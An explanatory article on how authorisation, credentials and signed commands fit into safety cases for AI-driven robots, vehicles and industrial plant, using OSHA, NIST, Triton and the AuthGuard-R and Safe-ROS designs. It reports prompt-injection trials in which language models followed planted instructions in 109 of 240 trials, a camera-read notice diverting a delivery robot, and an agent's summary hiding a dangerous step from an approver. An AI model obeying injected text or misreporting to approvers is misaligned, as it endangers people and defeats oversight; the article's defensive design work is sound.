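# Authorisation and credential controls in safety cases for AI-driven physical systems

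## Safety cases, credentials and permission to move a machine

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long used safety cases to justify putting systems into service. Credentials and authorisation come from computer security, where passwords, keys and access rules mostly protect data. When AI software can move a robot, a vehicle or the valves of a water plant, part of the safety case depends on which commands can reach the motors, who may send them and how far each permission extends.

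### A safety case in miniature

Take an industrial robot arm that a worker has to teach by hand. The worker stands within reach of the arm, holds a portable control box called a teach pendant, and leads the arm through its task. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and the hazard here is an arm under power with a person beside it. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, gives advice on this kind of work in its technical manual, and the advice fits into a very small safety case:

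- Claim: the arm will not seriously injure the person teaching it.
- Argument: during teaching no part of the arm moves faster than 250 millimetres per second, which gives the person time to step clear. All motion also stops if the person lets go of a switch on the pendant (the enabling device) or squeezes it hard.
- Evidence: speed measurements, stopping tests and the person's training record.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that connects them. The argument is easy to overlook because evidence usually fills most of the file. But even flawless measurements showing that a machine stays within 250 millimetres per second support a safety claim only if that speed is slow enough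 for a person to step away.

A defeater is a reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be false. For example, someone might raise the speed limit in the robot's settings a week after the tests. OSHA's partial answer is that employers can monitor a checksum, a short number computed from the safety settings that changes when the settings do. The checksum reveals the change afterwards, but does not prevent it or identify who made it.

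Another defeater is a command from someone or something other than the person teaching the robot. According to the same manual, that person must have control of the robot and the equipment around it. If a scheduling program elsewhere in the factory can start the conveyor next to the arm, the person may get hurt even if every measurement in the file is correct. So the case also needs a claim about who and what can issue a command while someone is within reach.

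The safety case also needs to specify what state the machine should enter when something goes wrong. A safe state is one in which the machine does no unacceptable harm. For the arm, this seems to be standstill, although an arm held up by hydraulic pressure can drop on a worker when a line bursts. For a vehicle, standstill may be the wrong choice. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher point out in *Impact of security on safety* that the centre of a traffic junction could be a hazardous place to stop.

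### The path of a command

A command to an AI-driven machine passes through five stages:

principal → agent → authorisation gate → controller → actuator

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots that take their plans from a language model, gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks the robot to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The operator is the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The system displays the request as a structured mission, and the operator signs it cryptographically before the robot sets off. The mission allows the robot to travel along the public corridor, carry that one package and use obstacle sensors. It does not allow the robot to enter private offices, record video or deliver to any other station.

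The agent is the AI software that chooses actions and issues commands on the principal's behalf. In the hospital it is a language model that breaks the mission into steps: drive, find the package, grasp it and deliver it. Chepuri and Srivastava treat the model as an untrusted source of proposals. It may suggest how to do the job, but it cannot grant itself new authority. Each proposal goes to an authorisation gate, a component outside the model that accepts or rejects every command before it reaches the machinery. Their gate compares the proposal with the signed mission using fixed rules, so a plausible explanation for a change of plan does not affect the result.

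After the gate, the rest of the path is ordinary control engineering. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the parts in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller interprets the measurement, compares it with a target and calculates an adjustment. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, then makes the adjustment. This last step, called actuation, turns a command into physical motion, force, flow or heat. There may also be an independent safety function outside this path, such as a relief valve or speed limiter, that works regardless of what the agent or the gate does.

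In an example from the NIST guide, a worker holds a badge to a reader, which passes the data to a door controller. The badge is a credential, something that a party presents to prove identity or permission. Passwords, keys, certificates and digital tokens are credentials too. The identity is the particular employee, as recorded in the system. Authentication checks that the party is who it says it is, and authorisation decides whether that party may pass this door at this hour. If so, the controller releases the lock. Someone who borrows the badge can also open the door, because the system checks the badge and infers who is holding it.

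An agent acting for someone adds a party to the transaction. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, separates two jobs that a service has to do in this case. It must authenticate the agent, and it must authenticate the human and establish what permission the human meant to delegate. Delegation means passing part of one's permission to another party, which may be an agent or a sub-agent that the first agent has called on for help.

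South finds that agents today often impersonate users rather than act under delegated authority, so a service cannot tell an agent's actions from the user's own. If an agent logs in to a plant with an operator's password and starts a pump, the log will show the operator's name whether or not the operator was at the desk. Investigators then cannot tell a human error from a software one, and a safety case that relies on operating records loses some of its evidence. Under true delegation, the agent has its own identity and proves what the operator has allowed it to do.

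A delegated permission's operating envelope is its set of machine-readable limits (place, speed, force, pressure, time). Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. A lease is a short-lived permission, often usable only once, that someone must renew or reissue for the work to continue.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and then 246 metres along waypoints that an AI model had chosen from orbital images and slope data, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The model was Claude, and its maker, Anthropic, describes in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* how it wrote the drive commands. Before sending the commands, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested their compatibility with the rover's flight software by running them through a software replica of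 the rover and checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The engineering team decided separately whether to send them. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody steers a rover live and there is time for both steps. Some industrial control loops complete a cycle in milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to review each command.

### Authorised and safe are different properties

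A command can have the right permission behind it and still hurt someone. It can also be harmless and have no permission at all.

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The hospital robot carries the right package along a clear corridor to Station 101. | The robot carries the package, just as smoothly, to Station 103. |
| **Unsafe** | A warehouse robot heads for the pallet its operator named, too fast to stop in the space it can rely on. | A worker knocks the power switch of a robot that a colleague is servicing, and the arm strikes the colleague's hand. |

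Chepuri and Srivastava put the distinction in formal terms. Write Π(s, t) for the set of actions that a mission authorises when the robot and its surroundings are in state s at time t. Write S(s, a) = 1 if action a is safe in state s, and S(s, a) = 0 if it is not. Their robot carries out a only when both conditions hold:

a ∈ Π(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Two separate gates do the checking, one for each condition, and neither can overrule a refusal by the other.

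The warehouse robot in the lower left of the table comes from Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of methods for checking a robot's actions before it performs them. The robot is travelling at 1.2 metres per second. Its perception and control take 0.25 seconds to react, it can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, and its designers want 0.2 metres to spare. The distance it needs is the distance covered while reacting, plus the braking distance, plus the margin:

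d = vτ + v²/2b + m = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres

where v is the speed, τ the delay, b the braking rate and m the margin. Something blocks the robot's view and cuts the clearance it can rely on to 0.8 metres. The instruction to fetch the pallet is as valid as it was a moment earlier, but the motion is now unsafe. At 1.0 metre per second the same sum comes to 0.76 metres, and the robot could carry on. Slowing down changes the answer on safety and leaves the permission exactly where it was.

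Or's review uses "authorisation" broadly, to mean the whole decision to let an action through, including the physical checks. That usage suits an engineer building a single checkpoint. In a safety case it can hide a missing physical check, because a reader who sees that a command "was authorised" may assume that somebody also checked the stopping distance. To avoid this, "authorisation" from here on means permission alone.

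In the upper right of the table, the robot's camera has captured a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, malicious or out of date. The new route involves no collision or speeding, so a check on physical safety alone would allow it.

An unauthorised movement matters to a safety case even if nobody gets hurt. The robot's safety model covers collisions and speeds, but not the patient at Station 101 who is waiting for the medicine. A safety case also covers only a stated use in a stated environment. The tests behind the hospital's case concern the routes, loads and places that the hospital had in mind when it commissioned them. Outside those conditions, the robot may well behave safely, but the tests don't provide evidence that it will.

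OSHA's manual includes the accident in the lower right, in which a robot started without anyone having decided that it should. The manual lists a missing or badly applied lockout among the possible causes. Lockout is the practice of locking a machine's power supply off while someone works on it. It is effectively an authorisation control, with the padlock as the gate and the key as the credential. It is also one of the few controls that secure both permission and safety with one device, because the person who holds the key is normally the person in danger, which is seldom true of digital credentials.

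Cryptography strengthens only the permission side. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. As Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge, it does not show that the mission is safe or even correctly written, and it offers no protection when the signed permission is too broad. Even if the chance of forging a signature is negligible, the system can still fail because the software that drew up the mission selected the wrong object or the robot mistook one room for another.

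That last error affects both conditions in the formula, since both depend on the state s, which the machine can only estimate. Suppose the warehouse robot's map is out of date and shows the aisle as clear. The command passes every check, and the robot drives into a pallet. This is what Or calls a silent failure, in which the system allows an action that it would have refused given the true state, or that the evidence it had was too weak to justify. Under the second half of that definition, an action on poor evidence counts as a failure even when it turns out well. This standard is strict but sensible for a safety case, which has to justify a decision before anyone knows how it will turn out.

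### How the known operator disappeared

Classical machine safety could leave most questions of authorisation unstated. The robot ran a program that an integrator had installed and tested, with a fence to keep people out, or a trained worker drove it slowly from the teach pendant. Anyone giving an order had to stand at the panel or hold the pendant, so physical position served as a credential. Under the heading "Unauthorized Access", OSHA's manual still discusses people who enter the robot's space and does not mention commands from an unauthorised source. NIST still advises keeping the keys on programmable controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming, which means that anyone who wants to change the program must walk up to the cabinet and turn a key.

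A known operator never guaranteed safety. Studies in Sweden and Japan, cited by OSHA, found that many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing and maintenance. The people giving commands at those times were authorised to do so and were often within reach of the arm. But having known operators did mean that only a few identifiable people could have caused a movement, and a safety case could assume this.

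Classical safety cases could also take the machine's behaviour largely for granted. According to Lee and colleagues, they depended on predictability, with the same inputs giving the same outputs. Once engineers had validated a system against fixed requirements, the justification held until the next design change. But Lee and colleagues concede that traditional cases already dealt with probabilistic risk, human control and gradual drift in how people use a system.

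Networking lets people do remotely what they once had to do at a control panel, so physical access no longer limits who can operate a machine. Early OT systems were isolated, with proprietary protocols and specialised hardware. NIST describes how operators then connected them to business systems, added remote access and adopted standard computers and network protocols. Field sites often have a remote link so that staff can run diagnostics and repairs from elsewhere. NIST's guide lists the incidents an OT system may face, including unauthorised changes to instructions, commands or alarm thresholds, which could damage equipment or endanger human life.

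Safety engineers were slow to absorb this, partly because a different department handled security. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the two disciplines have often had separate regulation, standards and cultures. They consider it no longer acceptable to assume that an "air gap", a physical separation from outside networks, makes a safety system immune to attack. Their hazard analysis of an experimental self-driving vehicle found that an attacker who fed false data to the component that plans its target speed could crash it into obstacles its laser sensors had already detected, or trigger the emergency brake at the wrong moment. The vehicle was not built to automotive standards, so the finding is weak evidence of how vulnerable cars on the road are. It does show that controlling a machine's inputs can amount to controlling the machine, even without forging a command.

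AI agents also weaken the assumption that the command reaching the machine is the one the person gave. With conventional software, a person presses a button or fills in a form, which South regards as a clear and auditable grant of intent. An agent has to infer both its task and the extent of its authority from less precise material, such as a spoken request, a scanned document or a forwarded email. The hospital operator asked for Station 101, the camera picked up a notice about Station 103, and the model combined the two. The result can be something the principal never asked for, even if every party in the chain has a valid credential.

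The agent may also change while its name and keys stay the same. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI applications depend on models that a third party maintains and may update without notice, and that some capabilities are discovered only after training or deployment. A certificate that identifies the agent before an update will identify it equally well afterwards, even if a different model is now producing the commands. An engineer who knows which fixed program sent a command can predict a good deal about the next one, but knowing which agent sent it helps much less.

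Governments have begun to treat AI agents in industrial plant as a separate subject. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, nine agencies from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The document focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents rather than older statistical methods, because combining the newer systems with operational technology raises more complex safety and security questions.

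### The OpenID Foundation's statement

Two months earlier, the OpenID Foundation had drawn a stronger conclusion about authorisation itself, in a paper that its community group on AI identity compiled and South edited (announced in OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025)). Most of the paper concerns agents that read files and call online services. Near the end, it discusses an agent that manages a city's water network or a fleet of delivery drones. For such an agent, South writes, authorisation "becomes a fundamental component of the system's safety case".

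In one paragraph, the paper recommends that the principal express the permission as a machine-readable policy, such as one that keeps reservoir levels between two values and caps the pressure at a third. It also recommends that the system tie the agent's identity firmly to its actions, so that investigators can reconstruct events, and that high-consequence decisions outside the policy go to a human operator. In March 2026 a subgroup of the same community group used the paper's wider analysis of agent security in recommendations for US government guidance, as described in the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*.

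The statement is hard to dispute if it means only that nobody can show a water network is safe while a stranger can open its valves. If it means that permission alone makes a command safe, the warehouse robot is a counterexample. The useful version lies somewhere between these readings, and its value depends on details that the paragraph leaves open. A policy can set a maximum pressure, and a gate can enforce it on every command, but somebody still has to show that the pipes will bear that pressure, that the gauge reads correctly and that the water has somewhere to go when the gate blocks a command to open a valve.

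## The safety argument, premise by premise

To include authorisation in a safety case, an engineer has to present it as an argument that an assessor can challenge. The conclusion is that no command the machine should have rejected causes hazardous motion (including force, flow and heat). Seven premises support this conclusion, and each has at least one plausible defeater.

| Premise | A defeater |
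|---|---|
| Every command passes the authorisation gate. | A contractor plugs a laptop into a pump controller's maintenance port, behind the gate. |
| The gate correctly identifies the sender. | A thief signs the command with an operator's stolen key. |
| The permission covers only actions that are safe in the machine's current state. | The permission dates from this morning, when the aisle was empty. Now someone is kneeling in it. |
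| The permission is still valid when the action takes effect. | The operator withdraws it two seconds after the gate has let a ten-second movement through. |
| Refusing a command leaves the machine in a safe state. | The gate refuses the command "lower" while a crane holds a load over a walkway. |
| Any human approval that the command needed is sound. | The approver reads a summary that the agent wrote, and the summary leaves out the dangerous step. |
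| The gate does not share a failure with the machine's other protections. | One administrator's password opens both the gate's rules and the interlock's settings. |

Lee and colleagues describe the classical safety argument as typically deductive and hierarchical, with a top-level claim broken down into claims about components, processes and operating conditions. Most of the table follows this structure. If the first four premises hold and any approvals are sound, every command that reaches the motors comes from the right party, falls within a current permission and is safe to carry out.

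The argument needs the premise about refusal because a gate could otherwise satisfy the conclusion by rejecting every command, including the command to set down a load it had allowed the crane to pick up. The premise about shared failures is needed because the other premises are never certain. The case therefore relies on an interlock or a relief valve to prevent harm when the gate fails, and that backup works only if whatever defeated the gate has not defeated it too.

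### What a proof leaves open

Chepuri and Srivastava prove something close to this conclusion for a hospital robot that needs both a signed mission and a separate safety check. They show by induction that every sequence of actions the robot carries out is both authorised and safe. The first action runs only if both gates accept it in the robot's starting state. Each later action runs only if both gates accept it in the state the robot has reached by then, so adding it to an authorised and safe sequence produces a longer sequence that is also authorised and safe.

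They also bound the chance that an attacker gets an unauthorised action past the authorisation gate:

P(bypass) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)

A hash collision would be two different missions with the same digital fingerprint, which would let an attacker swap one for the other under a genuine signature. Both probabilities are negligible for an attacker with realistic computing power. But the bound holds only if the gate's software applies its rules correctly. The proofs also assume that nobody can insert a command after the gate, that the keys stay secret, that the clock and the record of used missions are intact, and that the robot's estimate of its own state is trustworthy. Nearly all the remaining risk lies in these assumptions, and each way one could fail is a defeater.

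Some failures are mundane. Different AI models express actions in different formats, so a translation step standardises each proposal before it reaches the gate. If a bug in that step maps two different tool calls to the same standard action, the gate approves one action and the motors perform another, even without any forgery. Restoring the record of used missions from an old backup after a crash can make a finished mission valid again. A mission that an operator signed for a small service robot could also reach an industrial arm that accepts the same commands, so the gate must identify the machine it guards. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against relying on a robot name sent over the network, because an attacker can rewrite it in transit.

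The premise about the current state is probably the hardest to support, because people write permissions in advance and the surroundings keep changing. The review by Or includes a conservative test for this. Let U be the set of states that the sensor evidence cannot rule out. Let cₖ(a, s) measure how far action a would exceed limit k in state s, with zero or less meaning that the action stays within the limit. The machine may carry out a only if

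max cₖ(a, s) ≤ 0, taken over every state s in U and every limit k

The action has to stay within every limit in every state that might be the true one. When something blocks a sensor or a map goes out of date, U, the set of those states, should grow, and fewer actions will pass. The weak point is U, which can leave out the true state if the software treats an outdated map as current.

### Adding security to an existing safety case

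*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) examines what happens to a safety case when its readers stop assuming that everyone means well. It uses an illustrative outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the device, once deployed, delivers its service acceptably. Two claims support it. The first, about the present, relies on correct configuration, trained users and a supply chain that delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluated. The second, about the future, relies on detecting and responding to events such as component failures.

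They considered how security might affect each claim and looked for security measures that could support the affected ones. The hazards stayed the same, since an infusion pump can give an overdose whether the cause is a fault or an intruder. But the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident might change, because the original case had considered only non-malicious causes.

The revised outline has 22 claims, up from 16. One new claim is that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. Another is that it keeps information confidential, because leaked product details can make an attack easier. The claim about future events is now split into benign and malicious events. The claim about vulnerabilities, which covered only the product, now also covers its life cycle and the organisations involved. One reason is that a compromised software tool could insert malicious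 code into the device, or corrupt the safety evidence by suppressing a fault it had found.

The claims about configuration and training kept their wording but needed more detailed support, some of it concerning authorisation. To support the claim that the device is correctly configured, Bloomfield and colleagues selected measures from a NIST catalogue, including account management, enforcement of access rules, separation of duties and least privilege (giving each user only the access their work requires). For an infusion pump, the safety case would then specify who may change the dose limit.

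The team concluded that a significant portion of such a safety case has to address security explicitly, sometimes with substantial changes to the design. They worked on paper from an outline case, so their analysis shows which claims are exposed to attackers but not how much risk attackers add. They also found that extra security functions can interfere with reliability and availability, and they expected that it would be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test.

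Two of their observations apply especially to AI agents. They called it tricky to show that the delivered device is equivalent to the evaluated one after "small" changes to a digital system. A supplier's unannounced update to an AI model raises the same difficulty. They also pointed out that security measures weaken as attackers improve, which may shorten the useful life of installed equipment. Publishing a new attack method does not weaken a physical barrier such as a steel fence in this way. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports growing interest in writing assurance cases for security as well as safety.

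### The case for giving authorisation no safety credit

Safety credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case may attribute to a measure. If a relief valve opens 99 times out of 100 when the pressure is too high, the case can assume one burst for every hundred that would have happened without the valve. How much credit an authorisation gate should get is much less clear.

There is a good argument that the authorisation gate should earn no credit in the safety case. Since permission does not make a command safe, a machine's independent safety functions have to cope with the worst command that an honest operator or a malfunctioning AI model might send. If they can, they will also cope with the same command from an intruder, and the gate adds nothing to safety. If they can't, the machine is dangerous even without an intruder, and its engineers should fix that before they tighten the login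 rules. A safety function can also be small enough to test thoroughly or even prove correct, because it doesn't deal with identities, delegations or missions. The gate has to handle all of these correctly, under rules that people keep changing. Finally, giving the gate credit may tempt a designer to spend less on the safety functions, for example by fitting a cheaper valve.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a protection of this kind for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. The robot's navigation software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot programs, and its route-planning methods can make mistakes when sensor data is noisy. A separate monitor reads the robot's laser scanner. Its only rule is to stop the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres, regardless of who sent the robot or why. An interceptor between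 the navigation software and the wheels normally passes speed commands along, but replaces them with zeros when the monitor signals a stop.

The team verified the monitor's logic with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. The check showed that whenever the monitor registers that the robot is too close to something, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. The team also proved that a model of the interceptor sends only zeros while a stop is in force. In simulation, the monitor often had to intervene, even after they had adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot away from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time.

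"Eventually" sets no time limit, because the model checker cannot express one. This matters because, with the warehouse robot's reaction delay and braking rate from earlier, a robot that starts to react at 5 centimetres avoids contact only if it is moving slower than about 0.17 metres per second. Those figures are not the inspection robot's, but they show how heavily avoiding contact depends on speed and braking, which the proof does not cover.

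The prototype's monitor is also less independent of the navigation software than the design calls for. The two share a laser scanner, a vehicle and computing hardware, so a dirty lens could blind both. Benjumea and colleagues say that a final version should ideally have separate processors and redundant sensors. They also acknowledge that stopping does not guarantee a safe state if the robot comes to rest beside a hazard.

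In the model that was proved correct, the interceptor sets its stop flag to whatever the latest message contains, so a message with the value "false" lets the robot move again. The proof covers the effects of a message but not who sent it, so any program able to send that message could release the robot. Even a monitor that ignores identity therefore needs some control over who can send messages to the interceptor.

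### The case for treating it as a safety layer

An independent safety function can act only on what it can sense. A relief valve cannot detect that a fitter has removed a length of pipe downstream, nor can a speed limiter tell that a technician inside the fence believes the robot is switched off. Such facts are recorded mainly through permissions, such as a permit to work on the pipe or a padlock on the robot's power switch, and most people would agree that a lockout is relevant to safety.

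STATE16's founder and chief executive, Or, makes the related argument that a mathematical safety filter, which keeps a robot within physical limits, does not by itself settle whether the state estimate is valid, whether site policy permits the action or whether there is an adequate fallback. In Or's proposal, an action should go ahead only if it passes seven kinds of check: meaning, state, physical feasibility, timing, operational rules, fallback and audit. This supports giving credit to a gate that includes physical checks, but gives less support for crediting one that checks permission alone.

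A gate can also reduce how often the other protections have to work. An interlock that fails 1 time in 100 leads to fewer accidents if fewer dangerous commands reach it, and AI agents may produce many bad commands. When Chepuri and Srivastava planted misleading instructions in front of two language models planning robot missions, the models followed them in 109 of 240 trials. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. This is close to what its design guarantees, so the rate at which the models followed the instructions is more informative. It suggests how often an agent can stray when someone is trying to mislead it. However, the attacks aimed at deviations that a physical safety check would accept, so the trials measured unauthorised behaviour, not accidents prevented.

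The no-credit view seems right about limits that a device can sense and enforce regardless of the command, such as a maximum pressure or speed. It is weaker on hazards that depend on information recorded only in the permission. The standards that set integrity levels partly determine how much credit a designer may formally claim. But both views assume that the safety function will work when the gate has failed, an assumption that attackers tested in 2017.

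### Triton as a test of independence

In June and August 2017, malware reached the Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers formed a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment for shutting a process down safely in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. It also reports that the attackers got into the plant's office network, then moved through its operational technology (OT) network to the safety system.

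The malware, known as Triton or HatMan, changed the controllers' firmware in memory so that an attacker could run further code on them. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, explains that this alone would not have caused an accident, because a safety system does not run the process. A plant that is operating correctly keeps running even when its safety system is damaged. Physical harm requires the process and its safety system to fail together. Keeping the two independent is meant to make this rare, but an attacker who has crossed the OT network to reach the safety system is well placed to interfere with both.

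Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and an investigation then found the malware. The fail-safe design worked, but the FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware, and a version without them might have gone unnoticed. In December 2017 ICS-CERT wrote that it had no reason to suspect that the malware's creators had left the bugs unfixed. This outcome is therefore weak evidence that the plant's protections were independent.

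The malware had copied itself to other Triconex devices within hours, before the second shutdown, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Installing several controllers of the same model guards against one of them breaking down but offers little protection against software written to exploit that model.

The attack also shows that some permission controls can fail together with the system they protect. ICS-CERT considered limiting controller programming to a list of approved computers, but rejected this defence because attackers could work from an engineering workstation on the list. Later controllers accepted digital signatures on program updates, but the signing certificates were stored on the same workstation, so anyone who controlled it could sign any update.

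The controller's physical key switch, the kind NIST wants left at "Run", gave better protection. An attacker abroad cannot load a new program until someone at the plant turns the key to "PROGRAM". The defence is incomplete because plants change and sometimes need to reprogram their safety systems frequently, and because the malware, once installed, responded to the attacker whatever the key's position. The FBI recommends an alarm at the operator's station whenever the key is at "PROGRAM", and regular audits of the keys. In April 2026, a US advisory on attacks against industrial controllers, published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, still recommended that owners of Rockwell Automation devices put the physical mode switch in the run position.

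The Triton attack undermines the claim that a safety function does not need authorisation, because the function can always be reprogrammed by someone. But not every login and certificate deserves safety credit, since an attacker who compromised the workstation would also have defeated the ones on it. The key switch has a stronger case for credit because defeating it requires a separate action somewhere else.

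### The arithmetic of a shared credential

A small calculation shows how much a shared credential can matter. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a machine receives 2 hazardous commands a year, that the gate misses 1 in 100 of them and that an interlock fails 1 time in 100. If the two protections fail independently, the expected frequency is

2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 hazardous events a year

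or one in 5,000 years. Now suppose that one administrator's credential can both rewrite the gate's rules and switch off the interlock, and that the probability of someone stealing it and causing a hazardous event is 0.001 a year. The total becomes

0.0002 + 0.001 = 0.0012 events a year

or about one in 830 years. The shared credential now accounts for five-sixths of the risk. An interlock that is ten times as reliable would reduce the total only to 0.00102.

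Giving the interlock its own credential reduces the risk far more. If each credential has a 0.001 chance of being stolen in a given year, and stealing one doesn't help in stealing the other, the chance of both being stolen in the same year is one in a million. But the two must be separate in practice. If half the people who steal one credential also get the other, perhaps because an engineer keeps both on the same laptop, the chance of both being stolen together is still 0.0005 a year, more than double the risk from independent failures.

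Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is also optimistic, because it assumes the failures are independent. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) reviews experiments in which different people wrote programs for the same task, including a NASA-funded study of missile detection and one based on a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second program cut the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred. This was usually well short of what independence would predict, because separate developers tend to make similar mistakes on inputs that are inherently difficult.

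Suppose the interlock in the example is subject to the same effect, and stops only nine in ten of the commands that get past the gate. The first part of the sum becomes

2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 events a year

which is twice the contribution of the stolen credential. So the credential dominates only if the protections are otherwise close to independent. The experiments compared programs that did the same job, and a software gate has much less in common with a spring-loaded valve. A gate and a monitor that read the same laser scanner might do worse than the programs did.

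Independence can also change over time if one of the protections uses machine learning. In the same project, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that sorts network traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but of 170,603 test sessions, it now misclassified 784 that it had previously got right. Those could be the cases in which the network had been compensating for a weakness in another protection. The researchers did not study whether this happens in a vehicle, and they found no evidence to rule it out. An update that improves one protection on average may therefore make the two together less safe.

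### Attackers are not random failures

A security engineer might object to the whole calculation. Valves fail through wear and chance, so it makes sense to give them a failure rate. Attackers look for the one command in a hundred that the gate misses, then send it every time. The gate's miss rate against them is therefore 1, and only the interlock can stop the command. They can also keep trying, and if the interlock fails independently on 1 attempt in 100, it has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

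Attackers also learn. According to the FBI, the people behind Triton got back into a file server after the August 2017 shutdown to find out how the plant had responded. In their hazard analysis of an experimental self-driving vehicle, Bloomfield and colleagues assumed that the likelihood of a successful attack depends on the attacker's capability. They assumed an expert attacker, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. On this view, the figure of 0.001 is not based on any measurement, and adding it to a hardware failure rate gives a total that means very little.

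The best reply is to use the calculation to find out what the safety case depends on, without treating 0.001 as a forecast. In the example, the shared credential becomes the largest risk once the yearly chance of someone stealing and misusing it exceeds 0.0002. Showing that it is not the largest would require evidence that this happens less than once in 5,000 years, which is hard to imagine for a password. The designers should therefore separate the credentials, and they can decide this without knowing the true probability.

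The case can also claim that an attacker who already controls one thing cannot do another, for example that a person who controls the operator's workstation cannot change the interlock's settings. A tester can try to disprove this claim, and it doesn't require an estimate of how often people attack workstations. Similarly, the risk assessment that Bloomfield and colleagues describe ranks attack scenarios by the capability they require and the harm they could do.

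Failure rates are still useful for hazardous commands that nobody intended, such as an operator's slip or an instruction that an AI model misreads. They require some caution even there, because errors by AI agents may come in clusters. For example, the same misleading notice on a wall could send every robot in a fleet the wrong way at around the same time. A safety case that uses conditional claims for attacks and failure rates for accidents also will not produce a single annual figure to compare with a risk target.

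## Identity and credentials: knowing who sent the command

An authorisation gate has to identify the sender of a command correctly, and a command can have several senders at once. When an operator at a water company asks an AI agent to lower the water level in a reservoir, the command comes from the operator, a particular running copy of the agent and the computer running that copy. An intruder or a fault can replace any one of these while the other two remain genuine.

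### What the machine has to verify

Suppose the agent sends a pumping station the command "open valve 3 to 40 per cent". Before the station's gate passes it on, the gate needs answers to five questions:

- Which principal is behind the command? It should be someone with responsibility for this station.
- Which instance of the agent sent it? The company may run twenty copies of the same model, including one in a test environment that somebody has connected to the real plant by mistake.
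- Which device did it come from? A stolen key works just as well on a stranger's laptop, unless it sits in a security chip that signs messages and never releases the key.
- Is the message intact? Someone on the network may have changed 40 to 90.
- Is it fresh? Yesterday's command may be genuine in every detail and wrong for today.

Answering one question well does little to answer the others. A password, for instance, helps answer only the first, and shows at most that the sender knows the password. Many industrial controllers check none of the five. The original form of Modbus, a 1979 protocol still widely used in plants, has no field for proving who sent a message, so a controller acts on any message in the right format.

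### A signed command, step by step

A digital signature can settle most of these questions together. At the pumping station it would work like this:

1. The agent's computer generates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the computer, and anyone may have the public key.
2. The company's certificate authority, a service that vouches for keys, checks who is asking. It then issues a certificate linking the public key to a name ("agent 7, north district") for a fixed period, such as one month.
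3. The agent composes a message with the station's name, the action, the time of issue, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random number that the agent uses only once.
4. Software on the agent's computer calculates a signature from the message and the private key, and sends it with the message and the certificate.
5. The gate checks the certificate, the signature, the station's name, the times and the nonce. If all are in order, it records the nonce and passes the command on.

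Apart from the certificate and the station's name, the gate's rule is to accept a message m only if

V(pk, m, σ) = 1, n ∉ N and t₁ − δ ≤ t ≤ t₂ + δ

V is the verification procedure, which returns 1 if the signature σ matches the message and the public key pk. N is the set of nonces the gate has already accepted, and n is the new message's nonce. The gate's clock reads t, the message is valid from t₁ to t₂, and δ allows for disagreement between the gate's clock and the sender's.

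Changing 40 to 90 makes V return 0. If someone sends the same message twice, the gate rejects the second copy because it has already recorded the nonce. If an attacker blocks a command and delivers it an hour later, the gate has no record of its nonce but rejects it because it has expired. The expiry time also lets the gate delete old nonces. If commands last five seconds, the clocks may differ by two seconds and the station receives 50 commands a second, the gate must store nine seconds' worth, or 450 nonces. Without an expiry time, it would have to store every nonce forever.

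Replaying "open valve 3 to 40 per cent" a second later changes nothing, but five copies of "lower the fork by 10 centimetres" lower it by half a metre. Designers can therefore reduce the danger of replays by having agents send target positions instead of increments.

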